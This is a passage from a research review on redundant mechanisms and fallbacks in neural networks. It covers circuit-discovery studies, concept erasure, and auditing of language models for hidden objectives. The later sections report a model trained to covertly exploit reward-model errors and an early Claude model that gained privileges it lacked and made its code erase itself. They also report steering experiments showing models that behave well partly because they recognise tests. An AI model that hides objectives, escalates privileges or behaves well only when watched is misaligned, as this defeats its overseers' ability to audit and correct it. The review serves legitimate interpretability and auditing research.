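Each deletion changes the model in which the program tests the next edge, so the result can depend on the order of testing. In the earlier example, a neuron B = min(1, A₁ + A₂), and A₁ and A₂ both equal 1. If the program tests A₁'s edge first, B stays at 1 and the program deletes the edge. Deleting A₂'s edge as well would reduce B to 0, so the program keeps it. If the program tested A₂'s edge first, it would keep A₁'s instead. Both results are faithful, but a reader can't tell from either one that there was an alternative.

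In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) shuffled the order in which ACDC visited the attention heads within each layer of GPT-2. The circuits ACDC found for the name task had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them.

Other programs have similar problems. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every edge at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones. When Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the prompts, the method produced different circuits. A third approach gives every edge an adjustable switch and trains the switches to preserve the behaviour with as few edges as possible. The resulting circuit depends on the random starting point of the training.

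### Every explanation of a very small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough that they could test every circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in it that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed.

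They then asked which logical operation each neuron in a circuit might be performing. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Each circuit had an average of 536 interpretations consistent with its activations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons whose values affected the output as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and together they could be mapped onto the network in 159 ways.

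Larger networks had more circuit interpretations, with the median rising from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers were widened from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

These counts are probably higher than the number of different mechanisms. A circuit had to work but did not have to be minimal, so two of the 85 might differ only by a connection that does nothing. The finding that two different algorithms both passed a strict causal test is harder to dismiss.

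Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. That standard is reasonable for an engineer who wants to change a behaviour, but it is not enough for an auditor who wants to know whether anything else in the network could produce the behaviour.

### Searching for circuits that avoid each other

Chen and colleagues deliberately looked for alternatives in GPT-2. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The second search minimised

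L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap.

The four terms are low when the circuit gives the right answers alone, has few edges, leaves the model unable to do the task once removed, and avoids the earlier circuit. The λs set how much each of the last three counts. The overlap term is

L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ p_e, summed over the edges e in the earlier circuit,

where |E| is the number of edges in the model and p_e is how likely the search currently is to keep edge e.

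On the name task, this produced two circuits that chose the right name over the wrong one every time:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's edges | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, so the overlap is very small but about twice what chance would produce. Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. On other standard tasks, the overlap ranged from 5% to 11%.

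The researchers then ran the search 20 times, producing circuits of about 930 edges each. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits. Most of this variety did not depend on the penalty. Without it, different random starting points still produced 20 circuits with only 20 edges in common.

The 11 edges that the circuits share look a lot like a common core, although Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuits do not converge on one. Those edges could do most of the task by themselves, with over 90% accuracy, and without them the rest of the model did about as badly as guessing.

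### A circuit with three edges

The researchers found that three of those 11 edges were 86.7% accurate alone. They form a chain from the input through the first MLP block and head 10.7 to the output. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, lowers the scores of words that have already appeared.

This circuit could work simply by suppressing the name that appears more often. With every other edge cut, the head has no information about where to attend, so it should attend equally to every token so far. In a prompt where "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, it would then suppress "John" more. That is enough to pass a test that only compares the two names, even if the model would not output either one.

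The group also found that removing any one of these edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%, which is worse than guessing. This resembles a double knockout, but it is odd for a chain, because cutting one link already stops the signal along it. The second cut must reduce accuracy in some other way, so the result needs independent replication.

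When Chen and colleagues excluded all three edges from the search, they found no circuit that was more than 80% accurate on the full task. They found good circuits without the three edges after splitting the prompts by the order of the names. But the split makes the task easier, because the right answer within each group is always the first name or always the second, so a circuit could succeed by using position alone. The evidence therefore supports the claim that no single edge is essential, but not that GPT-2 can do the full task with all three removed.

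### Different circuits that compute the same thing

Makou and colleagues extracted the 75 circuits from models doing a copying task. The model reads a string of unrelated words, and when the beginning of the string appears again, it has to supply the word that came next the first time. The researchers varied how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixture, and ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models.

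Word frequency explained little of the variation between the circuits, although they seemed at first to specialise in rare or common words. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from the same frequency band had 38.5% of their edges in common on average, compared with 37% for two circuits from different bands.

Makou and colleagues tested for specialisation by starting with the edges that appeared in all five conditions and adding those found in only one. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band they came from and by 73 points on the others. Edges that seemed specific to rare words were therefore almost as useful for common ones.

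The circuits had a common core only if that core could include edges missing from one or two of the five conditions. In the largest model, the edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered just 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Adding the edges that appeared in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. One would expect this if many edges can partly substitute for one another, because each search would then leave out a different few.

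The group also swapped the models' internal states between prompts from different bands. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, the answer followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band worked no better.

Tests like these could be bad at detecting different mechanisms. To check, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table instead. In six of the models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that answering from the table depended on MLP blocks. Circuits for different rules shared 21% of their edges, while circuits for the same rule shared 79%, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they use different kinds of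 component, although two routes through the same heads might be harder to separate.

A smaller replication, on making verbs agree with their subjects, also found that circuits with different edges worked across bands.

### Why a circuit can look better than it is

Many studies use a looser test of faithfulness. If a circuit includes any edge from a component, they leave all of that component's outgoing edges intact. For a circuit that includes one of a head's 50 outgoing edges, the test also keeps the other 49, including those the search rejected.

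Makou and colleagues compared this looser test with one that kept only the chosen edges. For the edges that appeared in all five conditions, the looser test raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. An incomplete circuit can therefore look nearly perfect, and an auditor who relies on its score may stop looking for the missing parts.

### How many neurons does it take to change an answer?

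Yavuz studied a similar question at the level of single neurons. One test question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, but the model first has to identify the main character as Simba. Yavuz set 12 chosen neurons to the activations they had when the model was asked only who the main character is. In most cases, this made the model favour the intermediate answer, here Simba, over the right one, whereas doing the same to 12 random neurons never had this effect.

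Usually, only some of the 12 neurons were needed. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. Yavuz measured all 4,096 subsets for each question and often found two that shared no neurons but could each flip the answer. This happened for three of ten questions in Qwen, seven of ten in Llama and seven of eight in Gemma, counting only questions whose answers the full group could flip.

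These alternatives were much more common when the model was unsure. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the right answer led by less than 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the data, so the exact split means little, but arithmetic predicts the pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons can reduce the lead by 1. If the lead is 3, any four neurons can reverse it, and the group contains three separate sets of four. If the lead is 6, it takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must overlap. The neurons are the same in both cases, so separate subsets do not show separate mechanisms.

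The earlier experiment on capital cities is an even clearer warning. In that experiment, a group of 12 neurons mattered under zero ablation but not under resampling. For eight of the ten questions, the group contained separate subsets that each had at least half of the group's effect, but this did not mean that the model had two ways to remember a capital.

### Several mechanisms, or several samples of one?

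Chen and colleagues interpret their circuits as competing mechanisms that are all active in the intact model. Makou and colleagues think search programs pick from many equivalent versions of one computation. An auditor needs to know which is right, because a second mechanism might sustain a behaviour after the first is removed, but another version of the same mechanism would not.

The theoretical explanation in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* fits both interpretations. If each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the answer's score, many sets of edges must have nearly the same total, because there are so many possible sets. Small differences between the totals don't matter as long as the right answer scores clearly higher than the others.

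One mechanism can produce many circuits. Suppose 12 edges each add 1 to the right name's lead and nine others each subtract 1, so the full model's lead is 3. Any four of the 12 helpful edges give a lead of 4 by themselves. That makes 495 faithful circuits, including three that share no edges, all made of terms from the same sum. But none is a backup for another, because removing any one of them from the full model leaves a lead of 8 − 9 = −1, and the model gives the wrong name.

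The real circuits behave much like this. Removing circuit A from GPT-2 left 93% of circuit B's edges in place, but accuracy still fell to 46%. In the copying task, removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to below 0.5% in the other six, even though the circuits in the largest model contained, on average, only 2.8% of its edges. If a separate mechanism could have taken over, the behaviour should have survived.

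This evidence has two weaknesses. Chen and colleagues' search favoured circuits whose removal made the model fail the task, so it would tend to miss any circuit that other parts of the model could replace well. Makou and colleagues replaced the removed signals with signals from prompts that had no repetition, which may have passed misleading information to the rest of the model as well as removing the circuit's contribution.

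The name task also gives some evidence for different mechanisms. Circuits A and B have their edges in quite different layers, especially in the middle of the model. If the explanation of the three-edge circuit is right, that circuit suppresses the repeated name, while the name movers copy the other name. These are different ways to reach the same answer, and GPT-2 seems to use both at once.

The copying circuits are most likely samples of one mechanism spread over many edges. GPT-2 probably has more than one way to favour the right name, but the number of circuits a search can find is very weak evidence of how many ways it has. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot show whether the models themselves are degenerate, and say that showing this would require targeted ablations of several circuits.

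### Does a circuit recur across prompts and tasks?

A circuit for a task usually summarises many prompts, so it may not describe what the model does on any one of them. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in each of six tasks, including addition, the name task and school science questions. They studied five models, first using whole attention heads and MLP blocks as units and then using individual neurons. A prompt's circuit was the 10% of units with the largest estimated effect, and a task's circuit was the units that appeared in the circuits for at least half of its prompts.

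| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a typical prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit | 89% | 4% |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of large components were therefore consistent from prompt to prompt but hardly specific to a task, while circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but varied between prompts. An auditor who removes the large components behind a dangerous ability may mostly damage the model in general. Removing neurons does more targeted damage, but the model may rely on different neurons for the next prompt.

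One reason is that every task needs some of the large components. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks, which each contain thousands of neurons.

The figures in the table come from one method of estimating effects. Li and Subramani found the same contrast with a second method, but the two methods produced different circuits. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their components, while the first method's circuits for different tasks shared 56%. The choice of method therefore affected which components were in a circuit more than the choice of task did.

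The choice of example prompts matters too. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, ran a search many times on random subsets of the examples and kept only the parts that it chose nearly every time. If each run drops an example with probability p, and a part must be chosen in more than a fraction τ of the runs, the decision is guaranteed, with high confidence, to survive any

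r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

additions, deletions or substitutions of examples. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. In GPT-2, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate, so much of what a single search returns may be noise.

But voting can also hide redundancy. If two edges can replace each other and the search picks each half the time, neither gets enough votes to stay in the circuit.

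### Do separately trained networks find the same solution?

Training the same kind of network again can also produce a different solution. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 recurrent networks, which feed their activity at each step into the next. They used four tasks, including remembering recent signals and tracking a position from a series of movements. For each version of a task, they trained 50 networks from different random starting points until all had similarly low errors.

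The networks could still differ in their weights, how their activity changed over time, and how well they handled sequences or delays twice as long as in training. Huang and colleagues call this "solution degeneracy". This is variation between networks, like that between lobsters' stomach circuits, and it does not mean that any one network has a fallback.

Networks trained on harder tasks were more alike in their activity and in their errors on longer sequences, but less alike in their weights. Larger networks were more alike in all three respects. This gives some reason to hope that findings about one large model will apply to another, although a typical network in the study had only 128 units.

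The results partly support the prediction that networks with equal scores will differ under stress. The networks differed on longer sequences, but less when the task was hard. The study tested the networks with unusual inputs, not ablations, so it doesn't show whether the same damage would affect each network equally.

Ordinary training may also miss many possible solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes training networks with a penalty for activity that resembles that of earlier networks, much as Chen and colleagues penalised reused edges. The new networks did the same tasks but held information in constantly changing patterns of activity, whereas ordinary networks settled into stable states. Some new networks did better than ordinary ones under difficult, unfamiliar conditions.

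Language models from different families can also differ. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first identifying it. They make variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, then check whether a variant's internal activity is closer to that of its own model than to that of the other. The score is 1 if there is no consistent difference and 0 if the variant is always closer to its own model. On the name task, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. An auditor could therefore reasonably use a small Pythia model as a guide to how a larger one does this task, but GPT-2's name circuit would be a poor guide to either.

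## Have fallbacks been found behind the behaviours auditors look for?

Auditors want to know whether a model has a hidden objective, deceives people, or behaves well only because it suspects a test. These behaviours are harder to score than the name and copying tasks, where researchers can score an answer by looking at a single word. To find a fallback behind one of them, researchers would have to remove one internal cause, see the behaviour continue, and identify what was sustaining it. Several studies have tried to remove a cause, but no published study appears to have completed all three steps.

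### Erasing a concept

Auditors rarely know which heads or neurons a hidden objective would depend on, so researchers sometimes try to remove a concept instead of ablating specific components. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model behaves well because it recognises tests. The auditor records the model's activations on test prompts and on ordinary ones, then trains a linear classifier, which uses a weighted sum of the activations, to tell the two apart. Concept erasure changes the activations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can use them to do better than a guess made without them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) calls this condition "linear guardedness". The auditor then runs the model with the altered activations to see whether it still behaves well.

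*LEACE* (2023) introduced one such method and tested it by erasing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from language models. This made the models much worse at predicting text, while erasing randomly chosen directions had little or no effect, so the models had been using information about parts of speech. Another erasure method, SAL, made the predictions even worse. A test using only SAL would therefore have overestimated how much the models relied on parts of speech, much as a toxic morpholino makes a gene look more important than it is.

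If the behaviour doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may also encode the concept in a form that a linear classifier can't read. Suppose two neurons are each on for half of all prompts, and a prompt is a test whenever exactly one of them is on. Each neuron is then on for half of the tests and half of the ordinary prompts. Any weighted sum of the two has the same average on tests as on ordinary prompts, so LEACE changes neither neuron. The model can still recognise a test by computing the XOR of the two, which takes only a few more neurons. If the good behaviour continued, the experiment would show only that the model did not need the linear form of the concept on these prompts, and the behaviour could still depend on recognising tests.

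Even the linear form of an erased concept may survive. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) warns that the concept can leak to a simple classifier that uses the altered activations for another task. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also notes that an eraser fitted to one set of data may not work fully on new data.

Erasing the nonlinear forms too is difficult, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes earlier attempts as often incomplete. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, present a stronger method and measure how much useful information it destroys. Less was lost in more capable models, which separate concepts more cleanly. This loss matters to an auditor because a behaviour might stop after a thorough erasure only because the erasure damaged something else. Researchers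 who test an eraser therefore also check that the rest of the information is intact, as *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) explains.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that ablation can help determine whether a model uses a concept, but not how. This limit applies even when ablation clearly changes the model's behaviour.

### Models with a planted objective

Auditors can practise on a model whose hidden objective somebody else knows. Anthropic, an AI company, ran a game of this kind in 2025 and described it in *Auditing hidden objectives*. Developers often train models with a reward model, a program that scores responses in place of human raters but makes systematic errors. Anthropic taught a language model about these errors and trained it to exploit some of them without revealing that it was doing so. The model also exploited errors that it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

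Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, testing the model's behaviour and analysing its internals. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success depended heavily on access to training data samples, and that the team without access failed.

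The teams only had to name the objective, and there seems to be no published test of whether suppressing an internal cause would have stopped the model from pursuing it. Such a test would be interesting because the model might exploit an error either in pursuit of the general objective or out of a specific habit that its training had rewarded. Removing the general objective might stop the model from exploiting errors it had only read about, while the rewarded habits continued. This is a guess about where a fallback could be, and nobody has reported finding one there.

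Later work has made these games easier to repeat. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a copy of the model that anyone can study. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator did best with tools that used other models to write diverse prompts.

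In these audits, behaviours were easier to find in models trained on documents than in models trained on demonstrations, and harder to find in models better trained not to confess them. Different training may give the same behaviour different internal causes, or some models may just be better at concealing it. The audit scores can't distinguish these explanations because they measure whether the investigator found a behaviour, not what would have stopped it.

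### Concealment

Many studies of deception use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that describes a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned list. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it most. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* applied an SAE to the open copy of Anthropic's model and found 43 features whose activity differed reliably between answers that hid the objective and answers that admitted it. Some of these features came from the deceptive training, while others reflected patterns already in the model. Many could be parts of one process or reflect the wording of an evasive answer, so the count doesn't show that there are 43 routes to concealment.

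Anthropic observed concealment that nobody had planted in early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in April 2026. In one session, the model lacked permission to edit some files, found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have, and designed the code to erase itself afterwards. Features related to concealment and strategic manipulation were active at the time. Anthropic did not report what the model would have done in this case with those features suppressed.

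A different experiment on the same model comes closer to testing for a fallback. Anthropic varied the strength of a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" in a session where the model had gone looking for login credentials. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model did not consider searching for credentials and carried on with its task by ordinary means. When they strengthened it moderately, the model also searched less, because it more often recognised the task as unsafe and refused. A model can therefore avoid the same misconduct either by not considering it or by rejecting it, but the researchers did not block one of these routes to see whether the other would take over. Other work suggests that some models' safeguards depend on more than one internal direction, so weakening one need not remove the safeguard.

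### Suppressing test awareness

Developers have done the most work of this kind on test awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites testing by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

Researchers usually suppress a model's awareness of being tested by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the residual stream or subtracting one from it. They can build the vector by taking the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one describing a test and one describing ordinary use. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* tried this on a model that the researchers had trained to add a certain kind of label to its code during tests but not in ordinary use, so they knew what successful steering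 should do. Steering made the model behave during tests as if it were in ordinary use. The method can therefore work, at least on a difference that researchers trained into the model.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the report published with that model, describes the same kind of experiment on a model whose awareness had emerged in ordinary training. The researchers suppressed 14 vectors one at a time, including SAE features such as "Fake or suspicious content" and differences between pairs of prompts. They tested the model in situations where it could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself.

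| Test | Stated awareness before suppression | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the tempting scenarios, every vector reduced how often the model said it was being tested. Suppressing ten random features had a smaller effect on these statements and produced no misaligned actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on test awareness, but noted that even in the worst result it misbehaved less often than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, which did so in about 11% of the tempting scenarios without any suppression.

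Mythos Preview gave a similar result. Suppressing any of three vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly helping people with harmful requests. Deception rose only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it.

Other evidence is mixed. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo Research's Hobbhahn (2025) reports that removing awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and that injecting it reduced such behaviour. But Jonnalagadda (2026) describes a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff that edited a model's written reasoning partway through, adding or deleting sentences about being tested, and found little change in behaviour. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that suppressing awareness did not raise self-preservation scores in either of the models it reports on.

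### Was the suppression complete?

Fallbacks have probably not been found behind these behaviours. Subtracting a fixed vector is a dose in the sense described earlier, and the dose needed to cancel a signal differs between prompts. Suppose the signal for "this is a test" has a strength of 5 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the researchers subtract 3. The first prompt is left with a signal of 2 and the second with −2, which may lead the model to treat the situation as real. The researchers don't see how the model behaves with no signal on either prompt.

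Researchers can't always subtract more, because strong steering makes a model incoherent. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a strength of 0.1, on a scale where 1 is the typical size of the activations in the model's middle layer. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a strength of 0.01. Smaller effects in the newer model would therefore not show that it relied less on test awareness.

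Auditors also can't easily tell when a model has stopped being aware that it is being tested. The steering experiments on Claude mainly tracked how often the model mentioned a test, but a model can stop mentioning tests and still recognise them. Anthropic compared three other measures in Mythos 5: a tool that translates activations into words, a set of linear classifiers, and the model's answer when asked how realistic the situation had seemed. Each could distinguish tests from real use, but their results agreed only weakly on which conversations showed awareness. Either the measures are noisy or they detect different kinds of awareness. If they detect different kinds, suppressing one could leave another.

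There is some evidence that evaluation awareness comes in different kinds. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates reasoning that describes the user as testing the model's ability to follow instructions from reasoning that describes the user as testing its limits. One open model complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in conversations with the first kind of reasoning than in those with the second. A vector that suppresses both kinds could leave the average compliance rate almost unchanged.

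*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that before fine-tuning, the layers where steering most affected stated awareness were scattered through the model. After fine-tuning on example responses, the effect was limited to fewer layers. Steering one layer might therefore work well on a fine-tuned model but poorly on an earlier version.

Even a perfectly chosen vector leaves the prompt unchanged, so later layers could detect the test again from clues such as an invented company and a suspiciously convenient chance to destroy evidence. That would be a fallback for the awareness of being tested, and it would make the suppression experiments less reliable. None of these experiments looked for such a fallback by removing the main signal and then searching the later layers for a replacement.

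### What a small change can mean

When a model takes no misaligned actions on 100 prompts, its true rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 3%, so a rise to 1% or 2% after suppression may be noise. Sonnet 4.5's rise to 8% or 9% is harder to dismiss, even though it is the highest of 14 results, because the random features produced nothing similar. The evidence for Mythos 5 is weaker. Only one of its three vectors clearly both reduced stated awareness and increased misaligned behaviour, and some unrelated control vectors changed misaligned behaviour by a comparable amount.

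Incomplete suppression can also produce a real but small change. If removing test awareness entirely would raise misbehaviour to 40%, but the vector works on only a fifth of the prompts, the measured rate will be 8%. The rate will also be 8% if the vector works on every prompt and the model misbehaves on only 8% of them without that awareness. An auditor should worry much more about the first case, but cannot tell the two apart from the measured rate.

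Even if completely suppressing a model's test awareness changed its behaviour only slightly, that awareness could still have played a large part. Suppose a model refuses to delete evidence both because it suspects a test and because it has learned that deleting evidence is wrong, and either reason would be enough on its own. Suppressing the suspicion would then change nothing. Anthropic thinks Sonnet 4.5's improvement probably has several causes, some of them independent of test awareness. An independent fallback would be reassuring, because it would keep the model behaving well outside tests.

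The best evidence for a fallback comes from an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing awareness of being tested caused many more misaligned actions. Anthropic infers that later training improved the model in ways that do not depend on recognising tests. But suppression also worked better on the snapshot, where nearly every vector reduced stated awareness to zero. Some of the final model's apparent robustness may therefore come from awareness that the vectors failed to remove. To settle this, researchers would need to identify the other causes of good behaviour and suppress them along with the awareness, which they have not done.

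Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes flagged conversations in which translated activations suggested that the model represented its situation as a test, although its output never mentioned this. It behaved well in some of these conversations, but in others it took an unauthorised action even though it apparently represented the environment as fake. If this representation makes a model more careful on some prompts and more reckless on others, suppressing it could change many individual responses without changing the overall rate of misbehaviour.

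The need for such experiments has grown with the newest models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2 scored highly for test awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A high score means that the model's activations appeared to link the awareness to a particular choice. It doesn't show whether the awareness made the choice better or worse, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of this.

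## Where does the comparison between organisms and trained models fail?

No published experiment has clearly found a fallback behind the behaviours auditors care about most, so the case for expecting one depends partly on the comparison with organisms. Edelman and Gally argued that selection produces degeneracy because it acts on whole organisms and cannot assign responsibility to particular genes. Gradient descent, the algorithm that trains a model, seems to assign responsibility to particular weights, because it calculates how a small change in each weight would change the model's error and adjusts that weight accordingly.

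### Does gradient descent give each weight its own job?

Training can give two weights the same function even though it adjusts each one separately. Suppose a network's output is w₁ + w₂ and the right output is 1. The squared error is (1 − w₁ − w₂)², which has the same slope, −2(1 − w₁ − w₂), for both weights, so gradient descent always changes them by the same amount. If they start at 0.2 and 0, they end at 0.6 and 0.4, where the error is zero and the adjustments stop, although either weight alone could have produced the right output. Many developers also use weight decay, which penalises the squares of the weights. The penalty is 1² + 0² = 1 if one weight produces the whole output, but only 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 if each produces half.

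Training may not need to adjust every weight at every step. *Massive Redundancy in Gradient Transport Enables Sparse Online Learning* (2026) describes a small image-classifying transformer with 12 attention heads, in which only a few randomly chosen heads passed back adjustments at each step. Training needed somewhere between two and six heads to do this in order to work.

Overlap can therefore arise without selection, but Edelman and Gally's argument fails for a backup that does nothing until something breaks. In a population, mutations keep producing individuals that lack a working copy of some gene, and a backup helps those individuals survive. A trained model never loses components while it is in use. If a component has no effect on the output for any training text, its gradient is zero, so training can't improve it or offset weight decay. This is why McGrath and colleagues thought self-repair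 looked like a waste of parameters. The zero gradient also suggests that most backups in trained models do something useful while the model is intact, as GPT-2's backup name movers do.

The same reasoning applies to the neuron B = min(1, A₁ + A₂). When A₁ and A₂ both equal 1, a small change in either leaves B at 1, so both gradients are zero. Weight decay would slowly shrink both signals until their sum was close to 1, and after that, losing either would noticeably lower B. This may be one reason overlapping effects in language models usually add together instead of hiding each other completely.

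### What else produces overlap?

Excess capacity is one likely reason that trained models have dispensable components. Wang and Tu (2020), in *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components*, removed single components from translation models and found fewer dispensable ones in models trained on more data. They suggest that more data contains more patterns, which take more components to learn. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, found that deleting neurons did more damage to image classifiers that had only memorised their training images than to those that also worked on new images. Memorising may use up capacity that would otherwise be spare.

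Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, directly rewards overlap. Suppose the correct output is 1 and each unit is independently switched off 10% of the time. If one unit supplies the whole output, the average squared error is 0.1. If two units supply half each, exactly one is off 18% of the time, giving a squared error of 0.25, and both are off 1% of the time, giving a squared error of 1. The average squared error is then lower, at 0.18 × 0.25 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.055.

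Wang and Tu trained translation models with dropout rates of 0%, 10%, 30% and 50%, and generally found more dispensable components at higher rates. The models with 0% and 50% dropout translated about equally well, so translation quality can't explain why they differed in the number of dispensable components.

*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) reports attempts to edit facts stored in language models trained with and without dropout. One editing method worked better on models trained without dropout, perhaps because dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact. A second method worked equally well on both, and the researchers did not look for such copies.

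McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. But Liu and colleagues note that GPT-2 was trained with 10% dropout, while developers of large recent models have mostly stopped using it. GPT-2's backup heads are the best-studied fallback in any language model, and they may lead researchers to overestimate how much backup newer models have.

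Researchers have proposed other causes with less evidence:

- Features may share directions in the residual stream, which is known as superposition. If the directions for two features are 60 degrees apart, writing one unit of one feature also adds half a unit of the other, so a component that mainly serves one contributes to both. McGrath and colleagues mention superposition as a possible explanation for self-repair but did not test it.
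- Standard attention heads divide a fixed total of attention among the tokens, so a head cannot switch off when it has nothing to add. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a simplified model and treats rules that let heads switch off as a way to control overlap, which it calls redundancy.
- Training may damage components by accident, as McGrath and colleagues speculated. Deliberate damage can certainly teach recovery. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025), researchers randomly corrupted a model's internal state during training, so that it had to detect and correct the errors to do well.

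### Differences that change the predictions

A cell can change which genes are active after it loses one, as zebrafish cells did with the emilins. A model has no equivalent because its weights stay fixed during a run. When Quintana and colleagues kept a mouse's visual cortex silenced, other areas took over within days. If an auditor keeps a component ablated for a million separate prompts, the model will not adapt to the loss between the first prompt and the last.

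A trained model can also be copied exactly, so an auditor can run the same model on the same prompt with and without an ablation. Sakurai and colleagues had to compare injured slugs with different, uninjured ones. Variation between individuals therefore can't affect the auditor's comparison, although randomness in sampling the model's output still can.

Copies of a model all count as one individual, and a separately trained model may have different fallbacks. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained on the same task developed different internal structures, and calls this degeneracy. Paclet and Duprat warn against treating the spread of such solutions alone as a measure of degeneracy.

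Researchers also have far better access to a network than to an animal. McGrath and colleagues point out that they know every connection exactly, can read all the values at once and can run long series of interventions quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, so researchers could test the prediction that about 2% of pairs interact by checking every pair of heads instead of a sample. Checking every pair is much harder for smaller parts such as neurons, since Llama-7B has about 350,000 of them, which form some 62 billion pairs.

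Being able to read a value in a trained network doesn't show how important that value is. Morcos and Barrett found that neurons responding to only one category of image, such as cats, were no more important to the network than neurons with no obvious preference.

### Training after a loss

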